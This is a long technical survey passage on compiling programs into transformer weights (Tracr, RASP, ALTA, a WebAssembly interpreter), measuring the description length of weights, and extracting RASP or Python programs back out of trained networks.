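The guide DeepMind publishes with Tracr shows a single function call that takes the program, the vocabulary, the maximum length and a name for the start marker, and returns the finished model. The program and this call therefore describe the weights completely, so the weight description length is also short, even for the largest model in the table, which has three billion weights.

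In the example, the weights depend on the vocabulary only through its size and the place of "x" in it. For 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, stating those two numbers and the maximum length takes about 42 bits, in addition to the 392 for the program. If the compiler doesn't count as part of the language, the total must also include its source code, which fills about two dozen files. That is far more than the 32,704 bits of the smallest model but negligible next to 96 billion bits.

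The smallest model has a short description even without the compiler, because only about 45 of its 1,022 weights are nonzero. Each nonzero weight takes 10 bits to locate and a few more to identify which of a handful of values it has, so the whole list takes about 600 bits.

A compiled model's raw weight length is much greater than its function description length. Its weight description length, however, exceeds the length of the RASP source by little more than the fixed length of the compiler, regardless of how many weights there are. Most of the three billion weights are zeros that the transformer format requires.

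This argument compares the weights with the RASP source, which isn't always the shortest program for the function. A Python program can repeat a step as many times as the input requires, but in a RASP program each repetition has to be written out. So for some functions, the RASP source and the description of the weights based on it will both be much longer than the function description length.

A training script is a less useful description of a network than the source code of a compiled one. The script doesn't guarantee that the network follows the rule on new inputs, and rerunning it may produce different weights, as in 575-lab's two runs. A compiler avoids both problems, and the source code it compiles specifies what the network computes.

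According to the documentation in Tracr's code, the compiler's checks miss a few unsupported features, which then cause silent errors. Anyone who relies on the source program as a description of the network therefore has to compare the outputs of the two on actual inputs.

### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more compact, partly to see how a network packs many variables into few dimensions. They trained a single matrix that maps the 14 dimensions of the residual stream to fewer dimensions, and kept all other weights fixed. The model applies this matrix when a layer writes to the residual stream and its transpose when a layer reads from it. Training penalized errors in the output and departures from the original model's activations after each layer.

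With six dimensions, the model worked essentially as well as before, but its performance fell with fewer. Because the compiler labels every dimension, Lindner and colleagues could see what the matrix had kept. In a version with eight dimensions, the input dimension for "x" and the variables is_x and frac_prevs mostly had dimensions of their own. The letters a, b and c, which affect the answer only by being different from "x", had disappeared. The five position codes shared dimensions (called superposition), which causes little interference because only one position code is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce dimensions, was worse at separating what the task needs from what it doesn't.

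Multiplying the trained matrix into the neighbouring weights leaves a network six numbers wide. By the count above, this network has 438 weights, or 14,016 bits, less than half the original raw weight length. The weight description length goes up, however, because the matrix has 84 trained entries with no known formula. Storing them takes up to 2,688 bits, unless a script can repeat the training exactly.

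Compression can also change how a network works. Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts numbers without duplicates. The program finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting the smaller numbers, then moves it there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its activations after each layer had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The difference came from the target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot code and the compressed model appears to store as a single number.

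The source program still describes the compressed model's answers, but no longer describes every step correctly. Lindner and colleagues consider this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, since the labels would no longer be reliable, but also a way to learn how networks tend to represent information.

### Whether training finds the same programs

Compiled models would be good stand-ins for trained ones if training tended to arrive at RASP solutions. Weiss and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, including reversing, sorting and counting tokens. For each task they trained four transformers, each with the number of layers and heads that the RASP program needs. The best of the four reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth.

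Removing one layer lowered the average accuracy on reversing from 99.9% to 23.1%, so the program was a good predictor of the necessary size. The same change barely affected sorting, where accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller network seems to use a different sorting method that relies on the small alphabet. It can count how often each letter occurs and use the counts to determine which letter belongs in each place.

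Even networks of the predicted size often worked differently from the program. Their attention patterns clearly matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs when the input has a start marker. In the reversing network, the second layer matched the program, but the first computed the length differently. For three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues trained networks to imitate the program's attention patterns as well as perform the task. These networks were more than 99% accurate, and their attention patterns were similar to the program's. So the networks could represent the RASP solutions, even where ordinary training didn't produce them.

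Training can also produce a network that follows the program only on the lengths it was trained on. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. RASP programs for these tasks compile to one or two layers with a single head. The trained networks did well on lengths within the training range, such as 31 to 40, but their error rates rose towards 100% as soon as the strings were longer. When copying or swapping, they usually began correctly but stopped too early.

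A compiled model avoids that failure because it gives one output for each input position and so needs no stopping rule. It also has a length limit, since it has no encoding for positions beyond the maximum. Raising the limit only requires recompiling the same source program with a larger maximum.

### Benchmarks of compiled and retrained models

Researchers need many compiled models to test interpretability methods, but RASP programs are slow to write by hand. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. Most use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest model has 2.7 million parameters, or 86 million bits at 32 bits each.

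Thurnherr and Scheurer used language models to write some of the programs and wrote the rest themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced a correct RASP program for 57 of 101 test tasks within five attempts, while its success rate in Python was 96%. They checked each program, and then the compiled transformer, against the same 1,000 input-output pairs.

Compiled models are easy to interpret because most of their weights and activations are zero and every variable has its own labelled dimensions, which isn't true of trained networks. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on features that only trained networks have.

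In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more natural weights without losing the known program by training a new transformer to imitate the internal steps of a compiled one. During training, they ran both networks on two inputs and, in each network, copied the activations of a matching component from the second run into the first. They penalized any difference between the two networks' resulting outputs. In the new network, they also swapped the activations of components that have no counterpart in the program, and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components still influenced the answers.

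Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The other follows a mechanism researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something.

Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of several networks that find the fraction of "x" tokens with that of an ordinarily trained network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the retrained one. In tests on 16 retrained models, one of two interpretability methods for locating the components that matter was clearly better than the other. Earlier comparisons, some of them on compiled models, had found little difference between the two methods.

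These models match the program less reliably than a compiled model does. Swapping activations in one component that has no role in the program almost never changed the output of those 16 models. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the activations of all such components at once with their averages. After this change, the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens almost never came within 0.05 of the correct value, and it came within 0.25 only 84% of the time. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100% after the same change. Gupta and colleagues note that changing so many components together pushes the activations outside their usual range, and they expect ordinary trained networks to have similar problems.

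Retraining also means that the RASP source no longer determines the weights, which now depend on the random starting values and the training data. The source still gives the network's answers on the inputs tested, but the shortest known exact description of the weights is a script that repeats the training, as with the modular addition networks.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the method to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench and got eight usable models. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the retrained transformers failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs.

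In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then used the technique to make 100 networks from each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy, but how much that shows depends on the test lists, since only about one in 2,756 random lists meets the condition.

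Sun and Toneva then tested whether the networks' activations show which ones share a program. Their score is high if a network's activations resemble those of networks made from the comparison program at least as closely as those of other networks made from its own program. The score was high for networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. The activations distinguished the two methods even though all six programs compute the same function.

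## A universal computer compiled into a transformer

In RASP, a programmer has to write out every repetition of a step, but ALTA, a later language and compiler, allows loops. *ALTA* (2024) focuses on transformers whose layers share the same weights, so the network applies the same code at every layer. The language has limited support for numerical calculation, but it can express many deterministic algorithms, including one that runs other programs. Shaw and colleagues, whose team had developed ALTA, used it to compile a universal Turing machine into a transformer.

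### One layer for each step

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move the head. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

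Shaw and colleagues first give the code for a machine with one tape. Each cell of the tape is one position in the transformer's input. The position stores the cell's symbol, the machine's state and a mark that is 1 if the head is on that cell. One transformer layer carries out one step of the machine.

1. An attention head at every position finds the marked position and copies its symbol.
2. Two more attention heads check whether the mark is on the position immediately to the left or right.
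3. The MLP looks up the rule and updates the state everywhere. At the marked position, it also writes the new symbol and clears the mark. The neighbouring position in the direction of movement sets its own mark.

The full construction has separate tapes for the program, the input and intermediate work, plus an output tape for each possible answer. The machine writes each logit as a fraction, and an attention head does the division by averaging, which divides a sum by the number of positions. To get −3/4, for example, the head averages over four positions, one holding −3 and the others 0.

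A computation of 1,000 steps needs 1,002 layers, including two to calculate the scores. The layers share their weights, so a longer computation adds no parameters. The simulation is exact only if each attention head gives zero attention to every position it hasn't selected. Softmax approaches this as the attention scores get larger, which is why Tracr multiplies its scores by 100.

### A program in the embeddings

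Shaw and colleagues store the program in the embeddings of extra tokens, called prompt tokens, which they place before the input. Each embedding is a row of weights, one of which is 1 or −1 and represents one bit of the program. The other weights are the same in every row. The rest of the network is an interpreter, whose weights don't depend on the program or the length of the tape.

The prompt tokens also provide the cells of the work and output tapes, so a network built for long computations may have many more tokens than the program has bits. The machine reads the program tape in one direction and halts after the last bit. No attention head reads the program entries in the remaining rows, so they can have any value.

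### What the weights cost

Shaw and colleagues measure the length of the weights with a two-part code. A sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, and the sender must send the labels. The sender first sends a network, then sends the labels using a code based on the network's probabilities. The encoded labels are short if the network predicts them well. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the network that minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

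The first part requires a code for weights, which is equivalent to a probability distribution over them, called a prior. Weights with prior probability *p* take −log₂*p* bits to encode. The simplest suitable prior assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to the network compiled from each *n*-bit program and zero to all other weights. A compiled network then takes exactly as many bits as its program, because the interpreter is built into the code. This prior is enough for a proof but useless for training, since almost any trained network would have infinite code length.

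Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a more general code, called a variational code, in which groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves. The sender can adjust the curves' positions and widths, and specifies a distribution for each weight rather than an exact value. Each distribution adds its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the code length.

For the program entries, the prior has two narrow peaks of equal size, at −1 and 1. Choosing one peak takes 1 bit. An unused entry can keep the prior's own distribution, which adds no bits. If the prior were instead a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, by Shaw and colleagues' formula it would take about 1.7 bits per program bit just to get the sign right 99.9% of the time.

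Suppose the interpreter has 10,000 weights, which take four values equally often and so need 2 bits each. The program is 100 bits long, and each prompt token has 50 weights. The table compares a tape of 1,000 entries with one of a million, leaving out the fixed number of bits needed to describe the peaks.

| Measure | 1,000 entries | 1,000,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 60,000 | 50,010,000 |
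| Raw weight length, in bits | 1.92 million | 1.6 billion |
| Interpreter plus 1 bit for every tape entry | 21,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Interpreter, program length and program | 20,110 | 20,120 |
| Interpreter and program, unused entries free | 20,100 | 20,100 |

The longer tape multiplies the raw weight length by more than 800 but doesn't change the last row. Strictly, the last row is not a weight description length, because it doesn't specify values for the unused entries. The description in the row above avoids this problem by specifying where the program ends and setting every later entry to zero.

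The interpreter makes up nearly all of the 20,100 bits. For a program of a million bits, it would add only 2%. Its length is the constant in the invariance theorem, here for an interpreter written in transformer weights instead of a Python interpreter written in LISP.

### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

Shaw and colleagues consider a family of codes, one for each limit on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if its shortest total for any dataset is longer than the best total for programs within those limits by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data or the limits. As the limits grow, the shortest total approaches the Kolmogorov complexity of the best function plus the length of the encoded labels given that function. No other two-part code can beat this by more than a constant, so the code can exploit any computable pattern in the data. Shaw and colleagues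 prove that the code with bell curves belongs to such a family.

The guarantee is of little use for a small network, for which the constant may exceed everything else. It also applies only at the minimum of the objective, which training may never reach. Simulating a Turing machine is an inefficient use of a transformer, which can do many calculations in parallel. Shaw and colleagues therefore treat the construction as a worst case that a flexible code should improve on.

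An asymptotically optimal code also doesn't have to give every network a short description. It needs a short description for only one set of weights per function, and the descriptions of other weights that compute the same function can be much longer. Applying the code to an ordinary trained network, such as the one that adds modulo 113, could therefore produce a very long description even though the function is simple. Shaw and colleagues warn that such a code might not be useful for comparing networks that weren't trained to minimize their description length under it.

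The number of weights also depends on where the program is stored. Shaw and colleagues describe an alternative that stores it in the MLP, where the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length. Replacing the matrices with products of narrower ones, as DeMoss and colleagues did for modular addition, wouldn't help much, because the rank of the matrices also grows with the program's length.

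### Training for a short description

The theory does not establish whether training can find a short solution. Shaw and colleagues tested this by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights were set by hand on parity, the task of detecting whether a string has an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, and they tested the networks on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

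Shaw and colleagues compiled the hand-set solution with ALTA. Its attention and MLP weights implement the parity algorithm without simulating a Turing machine or using the prompt tokens. The algorithm moves through the string from right to left, one position per layer, flipping a stored bit at every 1. A 40-bit string therefore needs at least 40 layers, and the network has 42. Networks this deep wouldn't train unless their activations were kept in range, so the researchers added a tanh function, which limits numbers to between −1 and 1, and adapted the compiler to match.

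They trained some networks from random weights with the ordinary objective, which includes only the loss on the labels, and others with the variational objective. They tried two standard methods of updating weights with the variational objective, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Starting weights and objective | Bits for weights | Bits for labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
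| Random, ordinary | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random, variational, Adam | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Random, variational, SGD | 2.4 million | 158,000 | 49.6% |
| Compiled, variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Without any network, the sender could transmit the 100,000 labels in 100,000 bits. With the compiled network, the message takes only 870 bits. The network trained with Adam gets every training label right, but sending its weights takes 28 times as many bits as sending the labels directly. For the network trained with SGD, the second part of the message alone is longer than the plain list of labels.

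The compiled network shows that the optimizer failed, rather than the objective. Its total was over 3,000 times lower than that of the network trained with Adam, so the objective ranked the two correctly, but the optimizer did not find the better one. A total higher than those of the trained networks would have meant that the objective favoured the wrong solution. This is only one task, on a network much smaller than those the asymptotic theory addresses, and Shaw and colleagues did not try every way of setting the initial distributions.

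Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler case, an MLP with 16 hidden neurons that copies four bits. Hand-chosen weights gave a total of 98.7 bits. Training from random weights gave 337 bits at best, although that network also copied perfectly. The three bell curves in its prior had merged into a single hump, whereas the hand-chosen solution had narrow, separate peaks. Specifying a weight precisely takes many bits under a single hump. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent the curves from merging, or for a different kind of code.

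### Recurrent networks and formal languages

Earlier researchers had more success with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained such networks to minimize their own description length plus a penalty for their errors. The tasks included addition and recognizing patterns such as aⁿbⁿ, a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Many of the networks reached 100% accuracy and were small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove them correct for inputs of any length, which a test on strings of up to 40 bits can't do.

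Again, the difficulty is finding the solution. Ordinary training needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, and these description lengths don't. According to Abudy and colleagues, the method failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, because the search didn't reach a solution. Shaw and colleagues' objective is smooth, so the usual optimizers can run on it, but on parity those optimizers didn't find the short solution either.

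*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) tested whether common objectives would keep a perfect solution if training reached one. The researchers built an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that handles aⁿbⁿ perfectly, and compared it with networks with nearby weights under different objectives. The perfect network was a minimum when the objective included description length, but not when it penalized the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2).

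Abudy and colleagues later started training from perfect solutions to several algorithmic tasks. Penalties on weight size pushed the networks away from these solutions, but a description length penalty did not. The description length penalty counts the bits needed to write each weight as a fraction, so it is smaller for a weight of 100 than for one of 0.7316, whereas a size penalty is much larger for 100. In the modular addition networks, however, weight decay helped training reach the rule. Penalising weight size can therefore help training find short programs on some tasks and hinder it on others.

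### Looped transformers that run machine code

A transformer can also simulate something closer to an ordinary computer. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes how Giannou and colleagues did this in 2023 by feeding a ten-layer transformer's output back in as its input. Each pass carries out one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or negative. Programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can.

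Turkcan's own design has 22 instructions and needs eight layers. The network works on a table of 1,024 columns, each 155 numbers high, which holds the memory, the program and a counter showing which instruction is next. The first layer finds that instruction by matching the counter to the columns' position codes. Later layers read the numbers the instruction refers to, subtract them, write the result and update the counter. All 22 instructions use the same subtraction layer, because earlier layers prepare its inputs differently for each. The final layer resets stored values that have drifted slightly from 1 or −1, so rounding errors don't build up from one instruction to the next.

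Turkcan derived all 4.7 million weights by hand, without training. At 32 bits each, they take about 150 million bits. Each instruction is three 10-bit addresses, so a graphical game of 531 instructions takes 15,930 bits. The game is stored in the table, not the weights, and the same weights run any other program of up to 928 instructions.

### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta announced a transformer that runs programs as it generates text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C and C++ can compile to. The network takes the program as part of its input and generates an execution trace, token by token, until the program halts.

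To add 3 and 5, for example, the program puts each number on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, and then calls the add instruction. The trace records the values 3, 5 and 8, with changes of +1, +1 and −1 in the height of the stack. The network can't edit tokens it has already produced, so it works out the current height by adding up the changes so far. An attention head can do this by averaging the changes, and the network then multiplies the average by the number of tokens.

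Reading from memory requires attention to pick out one address. The method gives address *j* the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a request for address *i* has the query (*i*, 1). Their dot product is 2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)², which is largest when *j* equals *i*. For example, when the request is for address 5, the dot products for addresses 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24.

Keys and queries with only two numbers also make long traces practical. Ordinary attention compares each query with every earlier token, so each step takes longer as the trace grows. Two-dimensional keys can be treated as points in a plane, and only points on the outer boundary can have the highest score. A search along that boundary takes time proportional to the logarithm of the trace's length. Tzamos reports a speed of over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in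 under three minutes.

The network is small, with seven layers, a residual stream 36 numbers wide and 18 attention heads per layer. Based on the code in the post, it has 63,504 weights in its attention and MLP matrices, or about 2 million bits at 32 bits each. This excludes the embeddings and output weights.

### Compiled or trained?

The post is ambiguous about where these weights came from. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter whose behavior is encoded in its weights", which suggests training, but the next sentence refers to the compilation machinery that Percepta built to generate the weights. Percepta's code page describes the software as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights, which settles the question fairly well. A third-party adaptation, *mlx-transformer-vm*, also lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts of the original it has yet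 to reproduce. The interpreter's weights were therefore compiled. Tzamos leaves the training of large models with two-dimensional heads as an open question.

*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild that tested both routes. A software architect directed an AI system to reconstruct the method from Percepta's post alone. The rebuilt interpreter has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. Its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program, including ones for Fibonacci numbers and parity. This confirms the method but not Percepta's own network, because the rebuild uses a much smaller instruction set than WebAssembly.

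The same project tried to train a transformer to execute programs. The network learned to fetch both numbers for an addition perfectly but couldn't reliably add them. With training of increasing difficulty, it produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. Like the parity experiment, this shows a gap between what a transformer can represent and what training found. But the whole project took a day and a half without a graphics processor, so better training might well succeed.

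### Running a program and holding one

Shaw and colleagues' construction stores a particular program in its weights. Changing the program changes the prompt embeddings, which are weights, so the network computes a different function. Percepta's network takes the program as part of its input, so its weights and function stay the same whichever program it runs.

The function description length therefore measures different things in the two cases. If a network has the parity program in its prompt embeddings, `sum(x)%2` describes its answers on every string that fits within its limits. The same expression describes the answers of Percepta's network only when the input begins with a parity program. Percepta's network takes both a program and its data as input, so a short description of its function has to be an interpreter. The length of that description doesn't include the Sudoku solver or any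 other program a user might supply.

Tzamos proposes compiling individual programs into the weights as well, which would turn the general interpreter into a network for one task. The adaptation of Percepta's software lists a separate "specialize" command, apparently for this purpose. The computer needs the same program either way, but an analysis of the weights could find it only if it has been compiled into them.

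Someone checking a parity network can try every string up to a certain length, but an interpreter's inputs include every program that fits. Testing a sample of programs gives little evidence about the rest, so correctness has to be argued one instruction at a time. If the network carries out each instruction correctly from every possible state, it runs any program correctly until it exceeds its memory or numerical precision. A compiler's author can build this property into the weights, but for a trained interpreter, someone would have to establish it from the weights afterwards. That was already difficult for networks that only find the largest of four numbers.

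## RASP programs extracted from trained transformers

A compiler such as Tracr turns a RASP program into weights, but the weights of a trained transformer need not correspond to any short program. Researchers first made recovering code from weights easier by restricting the training, using a simpler kind of network, or working with compiled weights, for which a program certainly exists. A method published in 2026 works on transformers trained in the ordinary way, but only small ones.

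### Networks trained to be readable

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (*Learning Transformer Programs*, 2023) trained transformers under constraints that guarantee they can be translated into code. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, as in Tracr. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and a table of 0s and 1s pairs every query value with a single key value. The head attends only to the nearest position with the matching key. Each MLP layer reads two variables, so a lookup table can describe it completely.

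These choices are all-or-nothing, but training works by gradual adjustment. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each choice, moved the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 as training went on, and kept the most likely choices at the end. A fixed procedure then converted the network into Python code that computes exactly the same function.

"Learning Transformer Programs" tested its method on seven tasks from Weiss and colleagues' RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, depending on the task. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks, 98.4% on a sixth, and 75.7% on the last, listing the tokens in order of frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

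The code matches the network perfectly, but it is long. One program that sorts up to eight tokens has about 300 lines, not counting the weights that turn its variables into scores. It relies on many small heuristics, such as a head that attends to a 1 when producing early output positions and to a 4 when producing later ones. At 30 characters per line, 300 lines take 72,000 bits, a thousand times as many as `sorted(x)`.

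Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training. For many of the tasks, they could write a perfect program of the permitted form, but training didn't find one, much as Shaw and colleagues' optimizers missed the short solution for parity. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this work with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer.

### Recurrent networks turned into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, an automatic four-step method for extracting Python programs from recurrent networks.

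1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify the weights by changing the coordinates of the network's internal state, which leaves the outputs the same.
3. Group the internal states into clusters, and label the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas for how the labels change from one input symbol to the next, and put them in a Python loop.

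In a network that adds binary numbers, the internal states form four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program does ordinary addition with carrying. If `b` is the carry and `c` and `d` are the next two digits, it computes the new digit as `b ^ c ^ d` and the new carry as `b+c+d>1`. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verifier to show that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set.

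The second step can make the code much simpler. Without it, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list had formulas containing constants such as 190, 472 and 480, which came from the arbitrary coordinates that training had produced. The step turned this into a program that computes the same function using five variables that hold the last five numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that the recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so for each of the 30 tasks MIPS failed, a network had followed a simple rule on every test example, but MIPS didn't recover it. In some cases the network's internal states were too noisy to label exactly. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information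 in continuous quantities that have no natural whole-number labels.

### Decompiling weights that came from a program

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to translate weights into RASP. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each with Tracr, and trained on the resulting pairs of weights and programs. On 1,000 further programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. In a sample of the training data, about 60% of the programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program, so many of the test programs probably had an equivalent in the training data, which may have made the test easier.

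The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translates. Thurnherr and Riesen also point out that trained weights lack the regular pattern of zeros found in compiled ones.

Language models can now do similar work without special training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents wrote the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout. Other agents received the weights and the rules of the game and translated the networks into Python. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't write a strong Breakout network, produced code that matched one of the networks in every game state. But that network used only 4% of its available weights, while a network trained on the same game used nearly all of them.

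### Short programs and longer inputs

The RASP length generalization conjecture gives a theoretical reason to expect short programs in some trained transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed the conjecture, which says that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP, solves the task at every length. According to *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), RASP-L is meant to capture the computations that transformers easily learn in a form that carries over to other input sizes.

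Much of the later theory uses another dialect, C-RASP, whose programs count positions and compare the counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) summarizes the results. Under an idealized model of training, a transformer provably generalizes to longer inputs if the task has a C-RASP program, and experiments mostly agree. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives parity and Flipflop as examples of tasks with no such program, even in a version of C-RASP that can use positions. Flipflop is the task of deciding whether the last symbol other than *e* is a *b*. Researchers have observed transformers failing on longer inputs in both tasks.

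The prediction has limits. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP programs in general, no computable formula gives a training length that guarantees length generalization. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses a family of parity languages that have C-RASP programs but seem to contradict the theory, and suggests that transformers might generalize on them only after an astronomically large number of examples. Experimental results also conflict, since *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found good generalization on a class of languages where an earlier study, which tested only three of them, had reported failure.

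Even where the prediction holds, the trained network may not run the short program. Weiss and colleagues found that networks of the predicted size often work differently. Settling the question requires finding the program in the weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing so.

### Rewriting a whole transformer as a program

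The method first rewrites the entire transformer in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses the ordinary softmax. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which one-hot encode the token at each position and the position itself.

At the start of the network, the residual stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so each first-layer attention score is a product of two sums. Multiplying this product out gives four terms, one for each way of pairing the query's token or position with the key's token or position. Each term is a table of scores like the one Gross and colleagues inspected.

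Each table becomes one `select` line. Two `aggregate` lines compute the head's output, one by averaging tokens and the other by averaging positions. An `element_wise_op` line represents the MLP, and `project` lines convert each variable into a contribution to the logits. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. In a deeper network, the next layer takes all the resulting variables as inputs.

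Transformers modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2 apply layer normalization before each attention and MLP layer, subtracting the residual stream's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the normalized vector no longer splits into separate terms. If a constant can replace the standard deviation, the normalization becomes linear, and the neighbouring matrices can absorb it. Huang and colleagues prove that when this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

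In practice, the replacement is approximate. Huang and colleagues train the constants and then measure match accuracy, the share of inputs for which the program and the network agree on every output token. They require at least 90%.

The rewritten program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A transformer with four layers of four heads starts with two variables. In the first layer, each head makes an averaged copy of both, which brings the total to 10. Huang and colleagues also split the MLP into a separate operation for each variable, which doubles the total to 20. Every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the network ends with 20,000. The program also has a `select` line for every pair of variables each head can read. Heads in the fourth layer can read 2,000 variables, so that layer alone has 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, `select` lines. The whole program has 16,201,616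 lines, compared with 56 for a transformer with one layer of four heads.

### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues prune the program without writing out every line. They first remove connections between whole heads and MLP layers, each of which stands for many lines, then individual paths through the network, and finally individual `select` lines. Every connection has a gate that training can close, which replaces the information passing through it with a constant. The training objective rewards output probabilities close to the original network's and penalizes open gates. By varying the balance between these two goals, they get programs of different lengths, and they choose the shortest one that reaches 90% match accuracy.

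They then try to replace each remaining matrix with a primitive from a small library. One primitive matches identical tokens, another picks the previous position, and another attends to everything equally. The MLP primitives include one that changes nothing and one that keeps only the largest entry. When no primitive fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read. When none fits an MLP, they plot sample inputs against their effects on the output.

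Huang and colleagues extracted RASP programs from two transformers that find the most frequent letter in a string, one with a single layer and one with four. The two programs were essentially the same three lines.

1. `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` attends equally to all positions, so `a1` holds each token's share of the input.
2. `logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))` uses each letter's share as its score. A further setting makes the program ignore the markers at the start and end of the string.
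3. `prediction = softmax(logits1)` turns the scores into probabilities.

For "banana" with a marker at each end, `a1` holds 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n" and 1/8 for "b", so the answer is "a". The program agreed with the one-layer network on 99% of the sampled strings and with the four-layer network on nearly all of them.

The program for brackets nested at most four deep begins the same way, by finding the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is exactly one start marker, so its share gives the length of the string, and an MLP can compare the number of brackets still open with fixed limits. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are.

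### Copying a list

In another task, the network reads a list of distinct numbers (such as 14, 23, 6, 9) followed by a separator, then has to repeat the list. The extracted program uses two attention operations.

1. Each position attends to the one before it and stores that token in `a1`. The position holding 6, for example, stores 23.
2. The current position looks for an earlier position whose stored token equals its own token, and retrieves the token there.
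3. The retrieved token gets the highest score and becomes the next output.

After writing 23, the program finds the position that stored 23. That position holds 6, so the program writes 6 next. At the separator, a special rule retrieves the number after the start marker. A constant bonus for the end marker stops the program when nothing is left to copy. All the matrices in this program are primitives, and its match accuracy is 94%. The same mechanism, called an induction head, also occurs in language models.

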